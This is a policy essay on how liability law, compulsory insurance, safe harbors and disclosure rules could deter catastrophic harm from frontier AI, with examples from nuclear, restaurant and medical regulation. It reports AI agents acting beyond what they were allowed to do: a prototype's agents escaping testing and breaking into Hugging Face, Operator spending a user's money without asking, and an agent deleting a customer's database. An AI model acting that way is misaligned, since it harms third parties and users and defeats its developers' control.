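Compulsory insurance could deter the disaster in the example even without any near misses. An insurer would have to cover the $80 billion that the developer can't pay. If the premium equaled the expected loss, it would be $800 million a year, or $400 million if the developer took the precaution. The precaution would save the developer $400 million in premiums and $100 million in its own expected losses, so the developer would take it. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that could escape the $80 billion through bankruptcy has no reason to spend $800 million a year insuring it.

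Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a liability scheme for frontier AI developers modeled on the one for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be capped, no one else would be liable, and they would have to carry insurance for it.

Trout adds that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because they hesitate less than their rivals. An insurance premium turns a distant risk, which an optimistic founder can ignore, into a yearly bill.

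Insurers can also check what companies do. Nuclear insurers in the United States send specialized engineers to inspect plants. One insurer, which the utilities own, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

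But insurance can make companies careless, since somebody else pays for their accidents. In Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the same researcher accepts that insurers have sometimes failed to prevent this, or have underpriced their policies to win customers. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's checks prevent more harm than the added carelessness causes. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes. He favors a specialized insurer, ideally one that the developers own together, and would forbid any single developer from setting up its own private insurer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, though his employer did not fund the research.

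Insurers offer far too little coverage. Weil believed in 2024 that the largest policies stopped at around $10 billion. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the figure differed. That amount would pay for 0.3% of the disaster in the example. Insurers also appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from ordinary business policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

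Anthropic's warning about insurance comes from its filing to sell shares, submitted on October 26, 2026 and amended in November. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company was concerned about insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes its warning that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage." This warning is easy to believe, even though companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

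The nuclear industry once had a similar problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped a nuclear operator's liability at the most insurance the industry could get. Trout defends a cap for AI because premiums would be unaffordable without one and because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay by themselves, but argues that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make them scale back their work without making them more careful.

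Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because he thinks capping liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Regulators also know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make the most powerful AI systems safe. If a cap mainly keeps developers from scaling back their work, that is a drawback when scaling back is the only safe choice.

The level of the cap matters more than whether there is one. A cap of $100 billion would deter the disaster in the example just as well as unlimited liability. A cap of $10 billion, roughly the most Weil thought insurance would cover, would deter it less than no cap, because the developer could have paid $20 billion.

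Someone also has to bear the losses above the cap, and for nuclear accidents governments often do. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that governments can easily justify using public money to underwrite a private technology when the public benefit is unclear. A government that does so should at least charge developers for the protection, because otherwise taxpayers subsidize the risk.

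### What a liability bill would need

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill that lawmakers could adopt. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes it. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

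- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- at least $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill covers general-purpose models powerful enough to cause such harm and trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Startups, universities, deployers and users would be exempt, which addresses part of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to smaller companies. A developer that let anyone download its model would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model.

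These terms would make it much easier for victims of a catastrophe to win in court, but they would do less to prevent the catastrophe. The institute's summary includes no compulsory insurance and no extra damages for near misses. In the example, the developer would know it would certainly lose a lawsuit after the disaster, but it could still pay only $20 billion, so it would still decline the precaution. The bill would not cover the July break-in, because the damage was far too small.

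| Proposal | When the developer pays | How it deals with losses too big to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | After a catastrophe, without proof of carelessness | No specific measure in the summary |
| Weil | After any harm from the system's inherent dangers, without proof of carelessness | Punitive damages for near misses |
| Trout | After an event that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophe, without proof of carelessness | Compulsory insurance up to a cap, with government help above it |

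Weil's proposal and Trout's could work together. Harvard (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose combining strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then pay for much of the risk every year through premiums, and lawsuits over near misses would matter mainly for losses that nobody would insure.

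Lawmakers should apply the same test to other liability proposals, including the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the liability part of the SAFE AI Act. A bill that makes cases easier to win will deter ordinary harms. To deter a catastrophe, it also has to make the developer pay for the risk of causing more damage than it could cover before going bankrupt.

### Liability in place of regulation

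In September 2026 the investors David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale publicly favored relying on liability in place of regulation, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, opposed them. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had warned in August that voluntary safety standards could become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage. He called them a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI." FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

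There is a reasonable case for preferring liability to regulation. Large companies can shape rules to suit themselves, and a small company has to comply with a rule even if it never hurts anyone. Officials may also require the wrong precautions. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes can change its methods as soon as it learns something new, without waiting for a regulator to rewrite a rule.

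Today's liability law, however, would do very little to deter catastrophes if it replaced regulation. Anyone who wants lawsuits to replace regulation should also support strict liability, compulsory insurance and some charge for near misses. Without these measures, companies would have the least financial reason to reduce the biggest risks.

Anthropic's 2024 position had this weakness. In a letter opposing a California safety bill, SB 1047, it favored holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes over enforcing rules beforehand. It accepted liability if a developer's safety plan fell short of best practices and this contributed materially to the catastrophe. Weil objected that best practices might not be good enough, and that nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. Anthropic's 2026 warning about insurance supports his second objection. By then Amodei was proposing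 binding rules, including a government power to block dangerous training.

Even supporters of strong liability disagree about how much it can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability deals directly with the risks developers impose on other people. But he accepts that rules can help, and wants any new safety law to state that it does not replace the right to sue. Otherwise, a court might decide that a developer that followed the rules no longer has to pay damages.

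He also accepts that lawsuits cannot deter some dangers. If one developer publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and a rival then rushes out a dangerous model, the victims could not realistically sue the first developer. Victims also could not easily collect damages from a foreign company with no assets in their country. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials tend to worry more about politics than about damages, so liability would do little to restrain a state that was building dangerous AI.

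## Does publishing a risk shift responsibility away from the company?

Lawsuits are a much weaker deterrent if a company can defeat them by showing that it disclosed the danger beforehand. Frontier developers disclose many dangers, so it matters whether a warning shifts any responsibility to the people who receive it.

### Who can accept a risk

A warning sometimes clearly shifts responsibility to the person warned. If a mountain guide tells a client that a slope may avalanche, and the client could stay in the hut but insists on going, the client has taken on the risk. He understands the danger, can easily refuse it, and is risking his own life.

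But a warning rarely excuses anyone by itself. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines town officials who have to dig up and move hazardous waste. They fence off the site and warn people to stay away, but a curious resident goes in to look. Scanlon thinks the officials may not have wronged her, because they gave her a good chance to stay safe. But they also had a good reason to move the waste, and they took other precautions. Likewise, a developer that relies on its warnings has to show that the project was worth its risks and that it was careful in other ways.

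When those conditions are met, an informed customer can take on much of the responsibility. A security firm might read in a system card that a model's agents have broken out of test environments, and run them on its own network anyway. If the agents wreck the network, the firm bears most of the responsibility for that loss. Few customers are as well informed and as free to choose. System cards can run past a hundred pages, and an employee whose company adopts a model may have no real chance to refuse it.

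Customers also accept only the risks they know about. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post reporter, logged OpenAI's agent Operator into his online grocery account, and it spent $31.43 of his money on eggs without asking him. Fowler presumably knew that an experimental agent could make mistakes, but he had reason not to expect this one, because OpenAI had built safeguards to make Operator ask first.

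Third parties have not accepted the risks that a company discloses. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test and could not have called it off, so no warning could have made Hugging Face responsible for the break-in. Warnings about a global catastrophe are even less useful to bystanders, because they cannot go anywhere to escape it.

A precise warning can still help outsiders protect themselves. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face on July 8 that its agents were loose, Hugging Face could have replaced its exposed credentials, reducing both the harm and OpenAI's blame. But OpenAI would still have been responsible for any damage the agents did, because warning people of a danger does not make them responsible for avoiding it.

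### What a warning does in court

In American law, a doctrine called assumption of risk can defeat or reduce a claim by someone who knew of a danger and chose to face it. The doctrine doesn't apply to bystanders who made no such choice. Written waivers bind only the people who agree to them, and since 1963 California's courts have refused to enforce waivers of liability for negligence in services the public needs, such as hospital care.

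If a customer hasn't waived any claims, a warning matters mostly because ignoring it can count as carelessness. Suppose an AI agent costs a business $100,000, and a jury puts 55% of the fault on the business for ignoring a clear warning. In a California negligence suit, the business would receive $45,000. By Haykel's count, it would receive nothing in 33 states that bar recovery by plaintiffs with more than half the fault, or in five other jurisdictions that bar recovery by plaintiffs with any fault. Haykel worries that developers will often be able to argue that the user was at least half to blame.

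An adequate warning satisfies a maker's duty to warn. It does not satisfy the separate duty to design the product with reasonable care.

American law used to let manufacturers rely more on warnings. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. The 1965 version let a seller that gave an adequate warning assume that people would heed it, and treated a product as free of defects if it was safe for those who did. The 1998 products volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts rejects this. It requires a manufacturer to design a danger out of a product if it reasonably can, rather than leave much of the danger in place and add a warning.

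The Restatement gives the example of a garbage truck with a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away from the compactor. If a worker loses his balance on the rear step and his foot goes into the compactor, he can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because a warning can't prevent a slip.

A developer or toolmaker whose agent deletes a customer's database is in a similar position. A warning in the manual about destructive actions would have done little to protect PocketOS, but requiring the agent to ask a human before deleting anything might have prevented the deletion.

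A warning does more to protect a company from liability when nobody knows how to make its product safer. Some failures of frontier models have no known fix, so a plaintiff who has to propose a safer design may have none to offer. The plaintiff could still argue that the company should not have sold the product at all, but courts rarely accept that argument.

### The Illinois shield

A legislature can give disclosure much more legal effect than courts do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a 2026 bill, would have freed frontier developers from liability for some very large harms if they published certain documents. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

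The bill covered "critical harm," meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under this threshold, families could have sued if a developer's carelessness helped a terrorist kill 99 people and nobody else was badly hurt, but not if it helped kill 100. A developer might have owed $900 million for $900 million in property damage but nothing for $1 billion. Developers already have too little to lose from a disaster whose damage exceeds their assets, and the bill would have removed most of what they still had to lose.

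To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release that summarized its test results and what it had done about the risks. The protocol had to include high-level summaries of seven subjects, including testing, danger thresholds, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. The bill set no minimum standard for any of them. For instance, the protocol had to cover "whether and how" the developer would use outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could comply by stating that.

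Read literally, the duty to follow the protocol ended at release, so a developer could have described an excellent monitoring system and then neglected to run it after release. Both conditions refer to a release, so it is also unclear how they would apply to a model that escapes during testing, like OpenAI's July prototype.

Some developers would not have had to publish anything new. The bill waived both documents for a model if the developer did not reasonably foresee that it would differ materially in ability or risk from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a comparable protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The federal option was the best part of the bill because it would have let somebody outside the company examine the model.

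Developers could make "appropriate" redactions to both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The bill appointed nobody to check the redactions. A company that considered its test methods trade secrets could have blacked out much of what a victim's lawyer would want to read.

In return, a qualifying developer would have been liable only for critical harm that it caused intentionally or recklessly. Victims would have lost their negligence and product liability claims. Suppose engineers switch off a filter on questions about pathogens during an update, forget to turn it back on, and 200 people die. The families would have had no claim against the developer for this carelessness. To prove recklessness, they would normally have to show that the developer consciously ignored a serious risk. The published report might have helped them do so, because it would show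 which dangers the company knew about.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill in April, arguing that its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. The company hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, replied that people who run highly dangerous activities typically have to pay for the harm they cause, whatever their state of mind. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible."

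Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." This slightly overstates the protection it offered, since developers would still have been liable for harm they caused recklessly and for smaller harms they caused carelessly. Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Backing SB 3261 carried less risk for Anthropic than it would have for OpenAI, whose chatbot has far more young users.

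SB 3444 did not become law. In May the legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires outside safety audits. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the bill by then. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a title easily confused with SB 3444's. Within a few weeks, OpenAI had gone from seeking immunity in exchange for publishing documents to accepting audits, but its endorsement does not show that it has given up on immunity.

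### The case for safe harbors

SB 3444 was a poor version of a reasonable idea, the safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Other lawmakers have proposed stricter versions, including the federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, and California's SB 813. As amended in May 2025, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general charter private bodies to certify developers. Haykel summarizes both bills.

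| | SB 3444 | RISE Act | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Publishes a protocol and a report | Publishes documentation on matters such as training data, limitations and failure modes, and keeps it up to date | Passes a private body's audit |
| What it gains | Immunity for critical harms, unless it was reckless or meant them | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use the system, unless it was reckless or fraudulent | A defense it can raise against suits over injury or property damage |
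| Who judges its safety work | Nobody, unless it opts for federal testing | The professional who reads the documentation | The private body, which the attorney general can shut out |
| Whom a victim can still sue | An attacker or a careless deployer | The professional | The developer, though the defense may succeed |

The RISE Act comes closest to the moral case for warnings. A doctor can read about a system's failure modes and decide not to use it. If she does use it, she is responsible for the result, so an injured patient can still sue her. But the patient will generally have to prove that she was careless. If a careful doctor relied on a system with an undiscovered flaw, the patient might get nothing from either the doctor or the company.

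The best argument for safe harbors is that they reward candor. A company that publishes a frank account of its failures gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. If immunity removes that risk, the company can be more open, and other people can help fix the problems it reports. People are better off if this prevents the harm than if a court compensates them for it years later.

A safe harbor can also set a clear standard. Nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer, so a company can't be sure that careful precautions will satisfy a jury, and may hope that weak ones will. A developer would have a strong reason to spend $50 million on listed precautions if it knew they would protect it from lawsuits.

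All of this depends on the quality of the standard. Under SB 3444 and the RISE Act, a developer earns its protection mostly by publishing, so a company with weak safeguards could qualify by describing them honestly. SB 813 is better because it requires someone to judge the safeguards. But Haykel points out that the private bodies would need developers as paying clients and might compete by being lenient. An audit could go out of date within weeks, and the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice.

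Haykel also worries that reckless or cash-poor companies would stay out. That seems less serious, because they would remain fully exposed to lawsuits. The more basic problem is that nobody can yet certify that these systems are safe. OpenAI had cleared Operator for limited release before the agent bought the eggs, and an outside auditor might easily have cleared it too.

### The companies' warnings as evidence

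On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court to stop frontier development. Their complaint accepts the companies' warnings about catastrophic risk, saying "Defendants are not wrong," and uses those warnings against the companies.

The legal theory has several steps. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices, and a practice can be unlawful because it breaks some other law. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with the public's health or use of property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

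- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing human-level AI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The statute does not give private plaintiffs damages, and the nonprofits have not asked for any. They want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from independently carrying out or directing research into more capable ones.

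The plaintiffs want to prevent a harm that has not happened, so they need evidence that it is likely. There has been no AI catastrophe they could cite, but the companies' own warnings and risk estimates provide some of that evidence. California's rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own out-of-court statements against it. The rule does not extend to statements by other companies, so Amodei's 25% estimate is not automatically evidence against Meta.

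The plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue, which may be their easiest obstacle. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources from other work. A 2023 decision by California's Supreme Court gives them some support. It let a doctors' association sue an insurer on similar grounds, because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy.

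Proving the danger will be harder, because "really, really badly" is not a forecast about any particular Anthropic model. Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world may have been a joke, as a Hawaii resident conceded in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He had cited it in an earlier federal lawsuit to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until OpenAI could demonstrate its safety measures.

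The recent incidents are stronger evidence because they happened, but they mainly support a narrower order, such as one that forbids testing hacking agents without proper containment. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Nobody can predict an aircraft or a drug with complete certainty, and regulators allow them because people can test and monitor the risks. The criticism is fair, though OpenAI neither understood nor controlled what the July agents did.

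Even a judge who accepted the danger might decline to order a freeze. California courts can refuse an injunction under this law if it would make them manage a complicated area of economic policy that belongs to legislators or regulators. The order would also be hard to enforce, because the judge would have to decide, for example, whether a new model that was better at coding but worse at biology was "more capable." It would not bind any other developer, in California or in China.

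By November 13 no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. A complete freeze seems unlikely. A court could more easily justify an order about containment, which it could base on what the agents have already done.

### Do lawsuits teach companies to say less?

A lawyer advising a frontier developer could draw the unhelpful lesson from this suit that executives should speak mildly about risk. Of the leaders it quotes, Zuckerberg said the mildest things and so gave the plaintiffs the least to work with. But a company can be sued for calling its technology safe as well as for calling it dangerous. According to EPIC (2026), Florida's June lawsuit alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it was giving users dangerous medical advice.

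Staying silent about a risk also exposes a company legally. It can breach the duty to warn, and a company that is sued usually has to hand over relevant internal documents. More worryingly, companies might stop creating those documents. They could run fewer tests, write less down, or route every alarming result through a lawyer in the hope of keeping it confidential.

It is hard to know how often companies withhold warnings, because outsiders don't see the ones they withhold. Companies are fairly unlikely to withhold some warnings. Anthropic's warning about insurance, for example, appeared in a filing where omitting a serious risk can lead to shareholder lawsuits. Voluntary accounts of accidents, such as OpenAI's August report, are easier to withhold. LASST sued OpenAI about a month after that report appeared.

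*Catastrophic Liability* is more hopeful, arguing that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers because American courts judge them by whether they acted reasonably, and good records help prove that they did. Records of precautions do help in this way, but a record of a warning that the company did not act on increases its exposure. Lawsuits therefore probably encourage companies to publish their precautions but not their concerns, which would make their systems look safer to the public than they are.

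A published promise can similarly be used against a company in court. Plaintiffs can often cite a company's failure to follow its own safety rules as evidence of carelessness, so a company that promises little gives them less to use.

Lawmakers could reduce these pressures by requiring every developer to publish the same facts, so that none suffers for being unusually frank. Such laws may be vulnerable in court. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires a high-level summary of a model's training data, on free speech grounds. According to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a district court refused to block the law and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on appeal could undo other transparency laws. LASST, the group that sued OpenAI, has filed a brief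 defending AB 2013.

Another option is to keep a report out of court but allow other evidence of the same facts. Congress bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, but they can still prove what happened in other ways. A similar rule for AI would have kept OpenAI's August report from a jury, but the jury could still have seen the agents' logs. The drawback is the expense to plaintiffs. Hugging Face would have had to fight to get those logs, and it may already have been too small to afford a lawsuit.

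Lawmakers could also treat forecasts differently from findings. Since 1995, federal law has protected many of the forecasts that public companies make to investors, if they come with meaningful cautions. A comparable rule could stop plaintiffs from using an executive's general prediction about AI as proof that a particular product is dangerous. This would do little harm to victims' cases, because such predictions are weak evidence, and victims could still use a company's test results on a particular model.

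A company that discloses harm could also pay lower punitive damages, while victims still received full compensation. The discount would have to be large enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding the harm. Suppose a company faces $200 million in punitive damages and believes there is a 70% chance the harm will come to light if it keeps quiet. Hiding the harm would cost it $140 million on average, so it gains from reporting only if the discount is more than $60 million. If punitive damages were $400 million for concealed harm and still $200 million for reported harm, hiding would cost $280 million on average, and reporting would be cheaper without any discount.

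None of these measures would help much if a company avoided learning about a danger. Haykel suggests that when a plaintiff shows that an injury came from a departure from best practice, courts should presume the developer liable unless it proves otherwise. Lawmakers could extend that presumption to a developer that has no record of testing for the danger that caused the injury. A company would then have a reason to run the test and keep the result, even an embarrassing one.

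## How does disclosure reduce harm, and where has it worked?

A published fact makes nobody safer until somebody acts on it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), who run a research project on transparency at Harvard, studied eighteen policies that require companies or public bodies to publish particular facts. (This is David Weil, an economist, not Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses.) They describe how such a policy reduces harm, in roughly these steps:

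1. A company publishes a fact that people lacked.
2. People who could use the fact see it and understand it.
3. Those people have a better option and choose it.
4. The company notices that it is gaining or losing as a result, and improves.

A disclosure policy fails if any one step fails. Since 1983, American employers have had to provide data sheets on the hazardous chemicals in their workplaces. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the information. To avoid a hazard, even a worker who understood everything would have had to find another job or persuade a manager to buy different chemicals. The policy had little impact, according to Fung and colleagues.

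The color-coded terrorism warnings that the US government introduced in 2002 also gave people no useful way to respond when the threat level rose, and many came to ignore them. General warnings about AI catastrophe have the same weakness.

A policy can also change behavior without reducing harm. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read cookie labels and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels would change what these shoppers buy without helping to prevent heart disease.

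### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years, some of the best evidence for disclosure came from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their latest inspection grade, usually an A, B or C, in the window. Diners could read the grade at a glance and choose another restaurant nearby.

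*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterward, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung and his coauthors run, reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003.

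Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner, because the inspectors may have become more generous. After the cards appeared, a suspiciously large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, just enough for an A. So Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions across California, and estimated that compulsory cards cut admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles by 20%.

That finding became famous, and nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found a better explanation for the fall in illness. In the early 1990s, contaminated eggs, apparently mostly from one large ranch, caused a huge salmonella outbreak in southern California. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell, probably in large part because egg producers adopted stricter safety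 measures.

Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so they missed the peak. They also compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, including northern counties that had no outbreak to recover from. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, is a better comparison because the outbreak hit it too and it had no restaurant grades:

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
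|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County, with grades from January 1998 | 20.0 | 16.1 | Down 20% |
| Orange County, without grades | 20.3 | 12.0 | Down 41% |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The method showed about the same benefit there, although none of them had changed its grading. When the researchers corrected the method and compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California, the effect was close to zero.

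In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall in foodborne illness was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved health in neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the decline had begun in 1994 and that southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. Handan-Nader and Ho have the stronger case, because a grade card in a Los Angeles window is unlikely to have protected diners in San Diego, 120 miles away, as quickly as it protected diners in Los Angeles.

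The cards may still have prevented some illness. Only about 300 to 430 people a year went to a Los Angeles hospital with foodborne illness, so a single outbreak can hide a real improvement. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues warned that better-designed tests could miss even a substantial effect.

They did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue, and evidence from San Francisco also suggests that customers and restaurants respond to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing hygiene scores on Yelp, a review site, reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. Adding an alert for the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy from them by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second alert. But there is no good evidence that the Los Angeles cards kept people out of the hospital.

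### Factory pollution

After a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress made American factories report every year how much of each listed chemical they released. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by roughly 45% over about the first decade.

Some companies clearly responded to the rule. In 1988, as the first reports came due, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) note in *Targeting Transparency* that some chemical companies reduced pollution before the public and press had reacted. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in 1989 when the figures came out.

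It is much harder to say how much of the 45% came from disclosure. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and an international treaty was phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, some of which were on the list. Factories across the country also had to start reporting at the same time, so researchers had no comparable figures from before the rule and no similar group of factories that the rule didn't cover.

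The figures are also uncertain. The law let companies estimate their releases, so a factory could report less pollution just by changing its calculations. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of the book by Fung and his coauthors, adds that weak enforcement leaves the reports' accuracy in doubt.

Pounds released are also a poor measure of danger. A factory that replaced 1,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 10 pounds of a potent carcinogen would appear 99% cleaner. A public count of AI incidents would have the same flaw if a deleted file and a break-in each counted as one.

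### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. Several studies found that care in New York improved greatly. But the studies covered only patients who had the operation, so they could have missed harm to people surgeons turned away.

Suppose 100 patients need surgery, and 20 of them are very sick. With the operation, 1% of the healthier patients and 10% of the very sick patients die. Without it, 20% of the very sick patients die.

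| | Surgeon operates on everyone | Surgeon turns away the sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among the 80 healthier patients | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected deaths among the 20 sickest | 2 | 4 |
| Death rate among patients who had surgery | 2.8% | 1% |
| Total expected deaths | 2.8 | 4.8 |

A surgeon who turns away the sickest patients gets a much better score on a state report card, while more people die. The states adjusted the scores for how ill patients were, but surgeons may notice signs of trouble that no database records. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier patients because of the report cards.

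*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by studying elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they later had surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on therefore didn't affect which patients were studied. The study compared how care changed in the two states and in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994.

Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards led to more bypass operations but shifted them toward healthier patients. Costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, one benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. The researchers still concluded that the report cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run, but they did not study whether hospitals improved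 in the longer run.

Chatbot companies would face a similar temptation if they had to publish how often conversations about suicide went badly. They could improve that figure most easily by ending every such conversation immediately, which could abandon the users in the most danger. A better measure would also count the people the chatbot turned away.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

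Disclosure can also make the person disclosing behave worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each got advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. The experimenters paid some advisers more when the volunteer's guess was accurate and others more when it was high. Some of the advisers paid for high guesses had to disclose this conflict of interest.

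The advisers who wanted accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those who disclosed the conflict suggested about $24. The people who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions, so disclosure left them worse off.

Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned. If companies react the same way, a developer that has disclosed a danger may feel freer to go ahead. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because guessing the value of coins involves tiny stakes and no lasting effect on anyone's reputation.

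In 2014 Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so if they would have to disclose it. A developer might likewise skip a dangerous test if it would have to describe the test publicly, but it would find it much harder to avoid a risk that comes with its main product.

### Should lawmakers give up on disclosure?

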